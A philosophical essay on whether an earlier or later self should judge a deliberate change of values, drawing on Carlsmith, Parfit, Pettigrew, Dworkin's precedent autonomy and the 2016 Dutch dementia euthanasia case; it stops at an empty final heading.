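# Who should have the final say when values change through reflection: the earlier self or the later one

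## Who decides whether a change of values was an improvement

People's values usually change without any plan, but some people set out to change theirs. They read, argue, travel or meditate because they suspect that they care about the wrong things and want to find out. Societies sometimes do the same when they call a convention to rewrite their constitution. A person who goes through such a process may end up with values they would have rejected at the start, and someone then has to decide whether the change was an improvement. Philosophers disagree about who should decide, and doctors, constitutional lawyers and designers of AI systems face versions of the same question.

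Suppose Nora gives a tenth of her income to charity and thinks of herself as an altruist. She agrees to spend a year reading moral philosophy and serious fiction, and to follow the arguments wherever they lead. Her list includes a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who think they have reason to pursue only their own interests. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. By the end of the year Nora has stopped giving, thinks her old self was something of a dupe, and is grateful to the novel. The Nora who drew up the list would have been appalled. The novel comes from Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her, with more knowledge or better reasoning, would value. In Carlsmith's version, the altruist learns beforehand what the book would do to her and has to decide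 whether reading it would be brainwashing or a discovery. She already knows that she would call it a discovery afterwards, but this doesn't help her decide.

The earlier self is Nora when she drew up the list, and the later self is Nora when she finished it. Nothing here depends on whether the two are strictly the same person.

### Correcting a mistake and changing a value

Some changes of mind resemble Nora's but are much easier to handle. Carlsmith's Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. Doggo is really a simple robot without consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. If Alfred learned this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness, but his values would not have changed, because he cared about conscious animals and was wrong about whether Doggo was one. His earlier self, given the same information, would agree with his later self.

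This suggests a test, which is to give the earlier self every fact that the later self has. If she then agrees, the later self had only corrected a factual mistake. If she still objects, the two differ in what they value. The test is rough, because people do not store their values apart from their beliefs. Carlsmith contrasts them with an imaginary robot whose goal, making paperclips, is stored in a slot where anyone can read it. One could give that robot any amount of information and check that the goal had not changed. Of the eight examples of error that open the essay, Alfred's is more or less the only one that is plainly a mistake about means. Betty, for instance, feels passionately about a cause and would drop it if she learned that she had taken it up to impress a friend. It is hard to say whether she would be learning a fact or changing a value. Nora's case is harder still, because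 reading the novel is itself a way of finding out what an egoist's life is like.

Callard (2018) describes a related dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. If a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, she isn't really changing. If they are discontinuous, it is not clear what in her old outlook could support them, so an earlier self who judges by that outlook will have little reason to approve.

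At the start of the year, though, Nora did give *process approval*, which means she accepted a way of revising her values without knowing the result. *Outcome approval* is acceptance of the resulting values. A *sanctioned value change* is one produced by a process the earlier self approved beforehand. Nora's shift to egoism is a sanctioned change, but only her later self gives it outcome approval.

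### Three rules and the case that divides them

An *earlier-self veto* lets the earlier self reject the outcome even when she approved the process. Since she is gone by the time the outcome arrives, she has to rely on a written instruction, a forecast, or another person who holds her to her word, as the wife of Derek Parfit's young nobleman does. In one proposal for an AI that works out what humanity would want, a similar veto belongs to the Last Judge, a person who looks at the result before it takes effect and may refuse it. *Later-self authority* makes the judgement of the self who has completed the process final. *Two-sided endorsement* accepts a change only if both selves approve it.

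In every case in the table, the earlier self approved the process throughout. "Stands" means the new values count as the person's own, for her and for anyone who has to act on her behalf.

| Earlier self on the outcome | Later self on the outcome | Earlier-self veto | Later-self authority | Two-sided endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts (yes) | Accepts (yes) | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Accepts (yes) | Rejects (no) | Stands | Fails | Fails |
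| Rejects (no) | Accepts (yes) | Fails | Stands | Fails |
| Rejects (no) | Rejects (no) | Fails | Fails | Fails |

When the earlier and later selves agree about a change, giving either one the final say leads to the same verdict. If a man hoped to become more patient and is glad he did, both selves consider the change an improvement. If a woman grew callous over a year of reading cynical books, and her earlier self would have hated the change and her later self is ashamed of it, both consider it a change for the worse.

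The yes/no combination, in which the earlier self approves of the change and the later self does not, is a little odd. Suppose someone always wanted to be tougher, toughens up, and dislikes what he has become. An earlier-self veto does not stop this change, because the earlier self has no objection to it. But the later self is alive and unhappy, and he can usually start changing again without anyone's permission. The rule may need a supplement for this case, but few people would argue hard over it.

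The remaining case is Nora's. She approved the process, but her earlier self rejects the outcome and her later self accepts it. Most of the dispute is about this case. Her later self can argue that Nora took up the reading because she doubted her own views, and that if she may throw out any result she dislikes, the year could only have confirmed what she already thought. Her earlier self can reply that agreeing to a method is not agreeing to whatever it produces. Someone who trusts her calculator still concludes that she pressed a wrong key if it shows her monthly rent as nine million pounds. Nora chose the reading list because she expected it to improve her by standards she could recognise, so if it made her an egoist, that may be evidence that the list was bad. Both arguments seem right as far as they go. The first counts against letting the earlier self veto any result she dislikes, and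 the second counts against giving the later self the final say regardless of how her values changed.

A fourth rule, the *option-preserving constraint*, has no column in the table because it applies to steps, while the table sorts outcomes by who approves of them. The constraint allows values to change in any direction but forbids steps that no one can reverse. Nora could become an egoist, an ascetic or a nationalist, but she could not take a drug that made her incapable of changing her mind again. The drug would cause *lock-in*, a state in which values can no longer be revised in practice. The constraint would forbid it even if both Noras liked the values it fixed in place, and would allow a reversible change even if both disliked it. One can therefore combine the constraint with any of the other three rules, but on its own it does not determine whether Nora's egoism is an improvement.

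### Freezing and drift

Any of these rules can block a good change (*freezing*) or allow a bad one (*drift*). The extreme case of drift is *value drift* in the full sense, where values change with no adequate check on whether the change is an improvement.

An invented example shows how reducing one error can increase the other. Suppose that of 100 sanctioned changes, 60 are good and 40 are bad. Later selves are easy to please and accept 57 of the good changes and 34 of the bad. Earlier selves are suspicious of anything unfamiliar and accept 30 of the good and 4 of the bad. Later-self authority therefore blocks only 3 good changes (freezing) but lets 34 bad ones through (drift). An earlier-self veto lets only 4 bad changes through but blocks 30 good ones. Two-sided endorsement passes only the changes both selves accept, so it has at most as much drift as either of the other rules and at least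 as much freezing.

Lowering one error tends to raise the other, regardless of the numbers. Each added requirement of consent shrinks the set of changes that pass, so it can never increase drift or reduce freezing. At the extremes, a rule that forbids all change has no drift, and one that permits every change has no freezing. The tradeoff is not inevitable, but only a better judge can reduce both errors, for instance an earlier self who takes the trouble to understand what she is rejecting, or a later self who waits a year before judging the change.

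The example also relied on someone having already sorted the hundred changes into good and bad. In real life, the earlier and later selves disagree about how to sort them.

### When there are no moral facts to appeal to

The sorting is especially awkward for anyone who doubts that there are moral facts. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is the best-known attempt to keep ordinary moral talk without relying on such facts. The quasi-realist starts from moral psychology and treats a moral judgement as closer to a desire or a commitment than to a report. He then tries to justify saying what other people say, including that some moral claims are true and that a person can be wrong about them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, he differs from the realist in denying that moral facts explain anything. So he can't explain the later Nora's egoism by saying that the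 moral facts led her to it, or that she missed them.

Blackburn offers an account of improvement from the person's own point of view. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, quotes his explanation of what it is to fear that one is wrong. Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. He sees that other people hold bad opinions because they lack some of these qualities, and he thinks it would be smug to assume that he is exempt. On his account, to worry that a moral opinion is mistaken is to worry that one would give it up if one had more of the qualities one admires. Suppose a novel changes Nora's mind about charity. Her earlier and later selves may both still value information and coherence, so both could see it if the novel left her more confused. But as Ridge points out, admired qualities can conflict, and Blackburn's remarks do not settle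 which should win. If the novel made Nora more coherent but less sensitive, her later self would probably rank coherence higher than her earlier self did.

Claims of moral progress are open to the charge of Whiggishness, named after a style of British history-writing that presented the past as a march towards the institutions of the historian's own day. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) admits that talk of moral progress sounds at first "pretty Whiggish". Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008) that if people measure progress by how close the past came to their present views, even a random walk will look like progress. Suppose a society's outlook is a point on a line that moves one step left or right each year on the toss of a coin. The mean squared distance between its position *t* years ago and its position today is *t*, so the typical gap is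 ten steps for a century ago, five for twenty-five years ago, and zero for today. A historian who measures from the present will see a steady approach to today's views, even though every step was random. Holden Karnofsky's *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* reports that readers raised much the same objection to his suggestion that people should try to act in ways that will look good in hindsight. They said that later generations will judge us harshly, as we judge earlier ones, but only because views have changed at random.

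One answer Yudkowsky considers is that we do not in fact assume moral progress ends with us. He is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees, for example, and can easily imagine descendants who are sure that chimpanzees are persons and condemn us for how we treated them. But he concedes that being able to imagine wiser descendants does not prove that past changes were progress.

The charge counts against giving the later self authority, but it doesn't support giving the earlier self a veto. The same walk typically gets farther from its starting point over time, reaching five steps away after twenty-five years and ten after a hundred. An earlier self who judges by her own outlook will therefore tend to see decline wherever the later self sees progress, and she has no better grounds for her judgment than the later self has.

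A deeper worry is that quasi-realism may leave neither self able to doubt her own fundamental moral beliefs. In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Andy Egan calls a moral belief stable if no change that the believer would endorse as an improvement would lead her to abandon it. On Blackburn's account, to fear that a belief is mistaken is to fear that an improvement would dislodge it, so she has no reason to fear that her stable beliefs are mistaken. She can still think that other people's stable beliefs are mistaken, since she need not accept the starting points from which they judge. Egan concludes that quasi-realism commits me to thinking that I cannot be fundamentally wrong about morality, though others can. If Nora's altruism was stable before the year began and her egoism is stable now, something other than an endorsed improvement must have changed her, and each self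 is entitled to regard the other as fundamentally wrong and herself as immune to such error.

Whether a change counts as an improvement depends largely on who judges it. Egan explains stability in terms of a course of improving changes, and Ridge finds three ways to read this. The changes might be ones the believer would regard as improvements by her present standards, by the standards she has at the end, or at each stage by the standards she has then. The first two readings correspond closely to having the earlier and the later self as judge. Ridge prefers the third, because a belief that is stable in that sense is one the believer has no rational way to abandon. But a person's values can also change greatly through steps she regards as improvements at each stage. Nora may approve of every step when she takes it, even though in January she would have rejected the overall change.

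Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan's argument confuses changes that *are* improvements with changes that the believer *would regard* as improvements. Nora might keep a belief through every change she would regard as an improvement, yet lose it through a real improvement whose merits she would never see. Ridge thinks the point is sound but incomplete, because Blackburn never says exactly what state of mind "I might be mistaken" expresses. Ridge's own proposal relies on the difference between "could" and "would". To say that a belief might be false is, roughly, to say that some acceptable standard for forming beliefs would permit one, on the evidence, not to be much more confident of it than of its opposite. A standard can permit something without leading anyone to do it, just as the law permits Nora to scream but obeying the law will not lead her to. So she can be certain that no improvement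 would make her give up a belief, and still grant that some acceptable standard would permit her to be less confident of it. Ridge warns that this contrast is not enough by itself, since Egan could redefine stability in terms of permitted changes. His fuller account also assumes that a quasi-realist can make sense of degrees of confidence in moral claims, which he calls "no trivial commitment".

If a reply like this works, both Noras can say "I might be wrong" and mean it. That is worth having, but it gives neither of them a reason to let the other decide.

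### If there are moral facts

A moral realist, who thinks there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, can ask which Nora is more likely to be right. One reason to favor the later Nora is that she has read more. Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, examines a principle that would support favoring her. On this principle, a person should hold a certain degree of belief now if she reasonably expects that she will reasonably hold it in the future and will not then be in a worse position to judge. Harman allows that this may be correct for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth and the truth does not change, so a later self who is at least as well placed to judge is a kind of expert.

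Harman describes a drug that warps its user's perceptions, so that she makes terrible choices and is delighted with all of them. The user can predict this delight before taking the drug, but she should give it no weight.

For preferences, Harman rejects the corresponding principle altogether. A girl who has a child at fourteen will love the child and reasonably be glad that she had it. This is no reason to conceive at fourteen, because her later preference is reasonable only because of a love that does not yet exist. She will also be glad if she waits, so the same reasoning would also support not conceiving. Harman treats a more ordinary change of character in the same way. Someone who likes her tendency to challenge authority can foresee that joining the Army Reserves would make her more deferential and that she would come to value the change, but this does not show that she should join.

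So a realist who wants to defer to the later Nora has to know whether she has come to believe that egoism is correct or has merely grown fond of living for herself. Only the belief would be evidence for egoism, and then only some evidence, provided she is no worse placed to judge than she was before.

The realist also has to ask how the novel changed Nora's values. Carlsmith discusses a criterion he credits to Carl Shulman: it counts against a process of persuasion if the process would have worked whatever its content. If an equally gifted novelist could have made Nora a Stoic or a nationalist by the same means, her conversion would be little evidence about egoism. A realist can explain why, since a process that produces any conclusion with equal ease does not track the truth. Carlsmith observes that this explanation is unavailable if there is no independent truth to track, and the criterion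 then begins to look both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it would count against people's attachment to whatever home town and family they happen to have, which hardly anyone calls brainwashing. It is too narrow because it would miss messages that might take over a mind precisely because of what they contain.

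## A promise and a medical directive made against a later self

In *Later selves and moral principles*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) describes a man who enlists his wife to enforce an earlier-self veto. The man is a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that her husband is only his later self. By middle age his ideals have faded. He asks her to revoke the document and says that he releases her from the promise.

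Unlike Nora, who agreed to follow the arguments wherever they led, the young Russian never gave process approval, so his later self can't accuse him of going back on it. He sees the coming change as decay and wants to make sure it has no effect. If an earlier self should ever have a veto, this looks like a good case for one.

### Whom the wife promised

Most people think the recipient of a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit agrees, as long as the recipient is of sound mind. When he retells the story in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he adds a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat, despite his first order. The familiar exceptions involve clouded judgement. A smoker may beg for the cigarettes he told a friend to keep from him, and Odysseus, tied to the mast,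 may beg his crew to untie him. But the middle-aged Russian wants to keep his land after thinking about it, with no addiction or spell clouding his judgement.

Parfit concludes that the wife can believe the promise still binds her only if she believes that, in some sense, she did not make it to the man now asking. His theory of personal identity is meant to allow this belief. On what he calls the Simple View, whether some future person will be me is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. On the Complex View, which Parfit favours, it is a matter of continuity of body and mind, including links of memory, intention and character that can be stronger or weaker. He compares people to nations. Historians can say that Medieval England ended without supposing that some hidden fact changed on a particular day. In the same way, the wife can say that the young man, the self who could release her, no longer exists,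 because the traits he told her mattered most are gone. She is in the position of someone who promised a dying friend to help his children.

Parfit says that the Complex View makes the wife's belief more plausible but does not entail it. He also says that the case is partly about her feelings, since the man she loves is the one she married.

Suppose instead that there is just one man and he has changed his mind. Then he can release her from her promise, and she can consent without breaking it. That doesn't oblige her to consent, because the document gives the decision to her, and she may think that the peasants should have the land. She would then be refusing because of her own view about the land, not out of loyalty to a vanished husband.

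The story may be so appealing because many readers will like the young man's cause. The argument looks much worse with a different cause. Suppose the young man is a fanatic who signs the estates over to a sect that will drive the peasants off, and by the age of forty he is ashamed of this and begs his wife to revoke the document. He is in sound mind, he has lost ideals that he once called essential, and his wife married the fanatic. Parfit's reasoning applies just as well as before, but hardly anyone would want her to refuse. As a general rule, the argument would let a person protect any values from his own later judgement by calling them essential to him, whether he later becomes corrupt or learns something.

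The idea of successive selves can also support the older man's side. Elsewhere in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit discusses a boy who starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it in fifty years. Parfit argues that future selves, like future generations, have no vote, so their interests need special protection. If the middle-aged landowner is a different self, he would seem to need protection from the young socialist.

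Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, raises a related objection. If a promise can bind only the self who makes it, as Parfit holds, it is unclear how the young Russian can sign away land that his later self will inherit. Treating the document as a gift rather than a promise would not avoid the problem. People may give away their property without asking their heirs, but the young man does not own the land yet, so on Parfit's view he is giving away what will belong to somebody else.

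Beck also applies this reasoning to the wife. Some twenty years pass between the promise and the request, and on Parfit's account the links between a person's earlier and later selves weaken considerably in that time. If the husband has become a new self, perhaps she has too, in which case she never made the promise. If both have changed only partly, she keeps some of her obligation and he keeps some of his power to release her from it. Beck says we can only guess whether these cancel out. He even argues that the loss of the young man's ideals makes her his widow, so she is no longer the wife whose consent the document requires. Better wording in the document could fix that. It is harder to fix the problem of degrees, because a partly binding promise doesn't settle what she should do.

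### Weighing the selves against each other

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, deals with degrees by putting numbers on them. He treats a person as a kind of committee of past, present and future selves. He came to the problem while wondering whether to adopt a child, and becoming a parent is a standard philosophical example of a transformative experience. On his proposal, each self assigns each option a utility, a number for how much that self values the life the option would lead to. Each self also has a weight, and the weights add up to one. The person should choose the option with the highest weighted average utility.

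Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who can train as a police officer or work as a conservation officer. As she is now, she would find police work frustrating. But Pettigrew cites evidence that police training changes people's values, so she can expect to like the job once she has it. In fact she would then like it more than she would ever like conservation. Pettigrew gives these utilities:

| | Life as a police officer | Life as a conservation officer |
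|---|---|---|
| Past Aneri | 2 | 6 |
| Present Aneri | 2 | 6 |
| Future Aneri | 18 | 6 |

Let *w* be the weight of the future self, so that the other two share 1 − *w*. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights are. Police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which equals 2 + 16*w*. This is more than 6 when *w* is greater than 1/4. If Aneri gives her future self a weight of 0.2, police work scores 5.2 and she should turn it down. If she gives it 0.3, police work scores 6.8 and she should accept. Nothing about the jobs or her feelings has changed between the two calculations. (They also assume that an 18 means the same for one self as for another, a problem to which Pettigrew devotes a chapter.)

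The rule ignores whether the later self will be glad about the choice. Pettigrew imagines two pills. One makes him love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and it comes with lemon sorbet. The other makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate dark chocolate ice cream slightly less, and it comes with the ice cream. After the first pill he would prefer the other dessert, and after the second he would prefer the one he has. Yet the first is obviously the better deal, because he gets a dessert he loves rather than one he hates. Pettigrew infers that "I'll be glad I did it" is always bad reasoning, which is a harsher verdict than Harman's. The choice should depend on how much each future self would value the life it actually gets, so Nora's gratitude for the novel would not by itself count in favour of having read it.

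The result therefore depends on the weights. Equal weights can favour adapting to oppression over reducing it, even though they seem fair. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. Suppose a woman in an oppressive society could either campaign to make it somewhat better while keeping her values, or train herself to approve of the oppression. If, using the same numbers as in Aneri's case, campaigning scores 6 for all three of her selves and training herself scores 2, 2 and 18, equal weights favour training herself, by about 7.3 to 6. Pettigrew thinks it intolerable that a person should prefer to adapt to oppression when she could have reduced it. He has some sympathy for giving no weight to selves with impermissible values. But this wouldn't help with milder cases, where the person has merely compromised her principles for personal gain, or help anyone who is still trying to find out whether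 egoism is permissible.

Pettigrew's other suggestions all build on Parfit's idea that people have reason to care more about the selves they are more closely connected to. A self could get more weight the more memories, beliefs and experiences it shares with Aneri. A past self could get some weight if Aneri has benefited from its sacrifices, though this is little help to a man in another of Parfit's examples, who always wanted to be a poet and no longer does. Finally, a self could get more weight the closer its values are to Aneri's present values, counting only values that bear on the matters she is deciding. Pettigrew uses the young Russian to illustrate this last kind of connection.

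Pettigrew gives a later self less weight the further his values are from one's present values. In his example, Fernando can sign an irrevocable instruction to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires, but expects that by then he'll want his children to have the money. Pettigrew concludes that Fernando should sign, because his retired self has different values. He adds that if the retired Fernando would object more strongly, his values are further from Fernando's present ones and he gets less weight, so strong feelings can't dominate the decision. This works only if the weight falls fast enough. If the objection becomes twice as strong and its weight drops by a quarter, it counts for 50% more than before. But if the weight does fall fast enough, it falls just as fast for a later self who objects because he has discovered something important.

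How close each self's values are to his present ones also depends on when he makes the choice. At twenty-five the Russian gives most weight to the socialist and very little to the landowner. At fifty the same method gives most weight to the landowner, so his wife would get a different answer from him at each age. Pettigrew recognizes that shifting weights make preferences switch, and he shows that such a person can end up, through a series of choices, with something worse than she could otherwise have had. Fixed weights would prevent this, and he thinks equal weights are the only really principled fixed ones, but he finally argues that it is not irrational to be exploitable in this way. He may be right, and the weighting may work for one person deciding at one moment. But it can't settle a dispute between two selves who would set the weights differently.

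### Precedent autonomy

Doctors can be in the wife's position when a patient has signed an advance directive, a document setting out what should happen to her if she can no longer decide for herself. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gives the best-known argument for obeying it. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he first asks why anyone should respect choices that seem bad for the person making them. On the *evidentiary view*, we should respect them because people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin finds this unconvincing because we also let people act against what they themselves think is good for them, as many smokers do. He prefers the *integrity view*, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives around their own convictions.

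A directive has little force on the evidentiary view because, as Dworkin admits, people are not good judges of their interests in circumstances they have never experienced. It has a lot of force on the integrity view, since a person may care how her last years fit with the rest of her life. Dworkin calls her right to decide this in advance *precedent autonomy*.

Dworkin considers a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one, and who does ask when he is about to die. If he is still competent, Dworkin says, the doctors should give him the blood, even if he will be appalled by it tomorrow. But if an accident has deranged him and he will be appalled once he recovers, giving him the blood violates his autonomy, although he is asking for it. He would regret the transfusion in both cases, so regret does not explain the difference. Dworkin concludes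 that a later request overrides an earlier decision when it is a new exercise of autonomy, and that merely wanting something is not enough.

Dworkin and Parfit's young Russian both give an earlier self power over a later one, but they rely on opposite views of identity. The Russian's position depends on his later self being, in some sense, somebody else, while Dworkin's depends on the patient remaining the same person, since otherwise her directive would be an order about someone else's life. Dworkin believes that identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he says that if he is wrong, he would have to abandon many of his conclusions.

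Precedent autonomy is also much weaker than a veto for the earlier self, because it applies only if the person did not change her mind while she was still competent. The middle-aged Russian is competent, so by Dworkin's reasoning he can take back his decision, and so can the later Nora. But Dworkin also says that a patient has presumably lost the capacity for autonomy if her choices reflect no coherent character, "or perhaps even if they are radically discontinuous with the values" of her earlier life. If a radical change of values were enough to show incompetence, any sincere convert could be judged incompetent, and the earlier self would have a veto. Dworkin suggests this only tentatively, and he would do better to drop the clause.

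Dworkin accepts what he calls the austere consequences of his view. If a patient refused life-sustaining treatment in advance while competent, and later pleads for it when she has severe dementia, he holds that respect for her autonomy requires denying it. He allows that doctors may be unable to deny it, or may have other good reasons to treat her, but he insists that treating her would go against her autonomy.

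People usually discuss the case of Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, got to know. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in what looked like random order, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had ever met. In *Life's Dominion*, Dworkin asks readers to imagine that Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment, and he thinks doctors should follow it. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives* explains that he distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying the day, from critical interests, which leave a person genuinely worse off if they go unmet, and that he generally ranks the critical ones higher.

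The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death when the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that the law's duty to protect people living with disabilities, together with the shortcomings of deciding in advance, supports limits on what directives can do. On her view, Margo's happiness now can outweigh what Margo once wrote. This view protects the later self's interests without giving the later self authority, so it doesn't require Margo to judge anything.

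Agnieszka Jaworska's position lies between Dworkin's and Dresser's. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts most of Dworkin's framework but denies that patients with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. Her test is whether the patient can still value things. *Who decides now?* (2025), an article in the student newspaper The Justice, describes this as being able to care about something in a lasting and meaningful way, which does not require a grasp of one's life as a whole. If Margo cares about her painting in this way, her present wishes have a claim to respect as her own values. If she only finds it pleasant, Dworkin's argument is stronger. The test is harder to apply than Dworkin's or Dresser's, because someone would have to spend time with Margo to find out which is true, but its criterion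 is better, since people can value things without having a plan for their whole lives.

### The Dutch case

On 22 April 2016 a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia. Five bodies ruled on the doctor's actions, according to *Mutatis mutandis on euthanasia and advanced dementia in the Netherlands*. Four years earlier, the woman had signed a declaration asking for euthanasia once she had to go into a nursing home. The Dutch Bishops' Conference (2020), in *Reaction on behalf of the Dutch Bishop's Conference*, objected that the declaration was unclear about when this should happen, and that such an old document might no longer express her will. The bishops oppose euthanasia, but these are fair questions about any directive. The Tablet (2020), a Catholic weekly, reported that a doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee and later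 gave her the fatal drugs, and that she resisted the procedure.

Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, arguing that she should have done more to establish whether the patient wanted to go through with euthanasia. Alzheimer Europe's *Scope of euthanasia expanded in Dutch law* notes that the family supported the doctor. She was the first doctor to face prosecution since the euthanasia act of 2002, and a court acquitted her in September 2019. The case then went to the Supreme Court "in the interest of the law". *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020) explains this procedure as a request to clarify the law without further consequences for the physician.

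According to the Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation*, doctors were uncertain about what they could do because the leading opinion among them seemed to be stricter than the act itself. The Procurator General argued that Parliament had meant the act to spare people hopeless suffering if, while competent, they had made a written request to avoid it. If the request lost its force once the patient could no longer confirm it, it would be useless to the people who had written it for that very situation.

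The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal on 21 April 2020. According to its summary of the judgment, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia*, a doctor may grant a written request from a patient with advanced dementia if the case meets all the usual legal requirements, including unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. Alzheimer Europe reports that at least two doctors must agree and that the patient must have made the request while she could still express her will.

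The Dutch rule is less harsh than Dworkin's because it requires suffering, so a contented patient like Margo would not qualify, whatever she had written. Alliance VITA's *Dutch court approves euthanasia for people with dementia* (2020), by a group that campaigns against euthanasia, quotes the judgment on the patient's present behaviour. If her behaviour or remarks suggest that her condition is not the one she described in her request, a doctor should take them as signs that the directive may not apply. This does not let her revoke the directive, because they count only as evidence of whether the conditions her earlier self set have been met.

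Dutch News' *Supreme Court clears euthanasia doctor of murdering severe dementia patient* (2020) reports that the court also threw out the medical disciplinary board's written reprimand of the doctor, who had by then retired. The Royal Dutch Medical Association planned to take the judgment into account in the professional guidance it had been working on since 2017. Cardinal Willem Eijk, speaking for the bishops, complained that the court had only increased physicians' uncertainty by leaving each of them to interpret directives. He had a point, since the ruling does not make vague directives clearer. But few doctors have had to interpret one. Medical Xpress (2020) reports fewer than twenty cases of euthanasia in advanced dementia between 2002 and the trial in 2019.

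None of this applies directly to someone like Nora. A patient does not choose dementia as a way to revise her values, and nobody thinks that losing her memory puts her in a better position to judge them. Nora's reading was supposed to improve her judgment, and she is still competent at the end of it. The medical cases support giving authority to an earlier self when the later one can no longer reason about the question. If Nora had signed a paper in January telling her friends to ignore anything she later said in favour of egoism, they could not cite the Dutch court to defend obeying it.

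### How well people foresee their own change

Anyone who signs a directive or agrees to a year of reading has at least a vague idea of how much she will change, but there is evidence that people underestimate it. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, measured the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked them how much they had changed in the past decade, how much they expected to change in the next one, or both. Young, middle-aged and older people all thought they had changed a lot and would change relatively little in the future. People also overpaid for future opportunities to indulge their present preferences.

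The argument that this is an illusion relies on comparing memories with predictions. If people of thirty expect to change little by forty, and people of forty remember changing a lot since thirty, then at least one group is probably wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that the study had no data on actual change and relied on participants' memories of themselves. If the forty-year-olds exaggerate how different they used to be, the gap will appear even when the thirty-year-olds predict perfectly.

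Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Harris and Busseri did this in 2019 with a sample of American adults and found that most either predicted their future life satisfaction accurately or overestimated how much it would change. Quoidbach and his colleagues replied that the two teams disagreed because Harris and Busseri had looked at average trends instead of differences between individuals. An average can stay flat while half the people in a group become happier and the other half less happy. Busseri and Harris disputed this explanation in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (2020) and stood by their finding. But life satisfaction is a poor stand-in for values. A woman can be as content at fifty as she was at thirty and care about entirely different things, so the longitudinal result does not show that she would have predicted the change in her values.

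The young Russian avoids this problem because he correctly predicted how he would change. Any fault in his plan lies elsewhere. Patients who write directives are more likely to have the problem, at least on the evidentiary view, because they have to guess what they will want in a state they have never been in. If people do underestimate how much their values will change, that also weakens process approval, because someone who expects a year's reading to leave her values mostly unchanged has not thought very hard about what she is agreeing to.

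## Rosati's test of approval from both sides

If Nora is a poor judge of what a year's reading will do to her, she could look for a better judge who is still, in some sense, Nora. The philosopher Peter Railton built a theory of a person's good on this idea. In *Moral Realism* (1986) he describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows everything about his body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

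Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie's *idealised self*. His role is to advise Lonnie, who shouldn't simply copy him. For example, Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a doctor, because he already knows whatever a doctor could tell him, but he would want Lonnie to see one. The relevant advice is what the idealised self would want for the actual self if he were about to take that self's place.

Railton thought a conception of someone's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it might not appeal to him even when he was rational and aware. Lonnie avoids this problem because he and his idealised self, Lonnie-Plus, both want Lonnie to feel better, so he would take the advice if he heard it. But the more an idealised self has to know, the less she may have in common with the person she advises.

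### An adviser who may be a stranger

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts with choices between ways of living, such as a religious life and a secular one. A person will come to value some of what she finds in either life, so to compare them she has to compare the loves and hates of the different people she would become. Theories like Railton's leave the comparison to an adviser who, in the words of Norlin's (1995) review, comprehends each life "both intellectually and imaginatively". Rosati doubts that such an adviser could exist or that anyone would have to listen to one.

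The adviser would need a nun's devotion to know what a convent is like for a nun, but she would have to lack that devotion to know what it is like to live happily without God. She can't do both at once. If she tries the two lives in turn, the first may change how she judges the second. Murphy (1999) quotes the philosopher David Sobel's related argument that the limitations these theories idealise away do much to shape how people value things. An adviser who never gets tired or bored may be unable to tell what a holiday is worth to someone who does.

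Even an adviser who managed all this might have no authority. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, reports Rosati's complaint that the theory identifies a person with her current motivations, although she may have an ideal of herself that conflicts with them. Suppose a timid man would like to be brave. His fully informed self could be just as timid and aware of more risks, and it's not clear why he should take that self's advice about whether to change. Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are themselves part of what motivates people, so the fully informed self will inherit them. This helps the timid man, but his ideal might not survive full information, and his adviser would then no longer see any reason to be brave.

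### Two tiers

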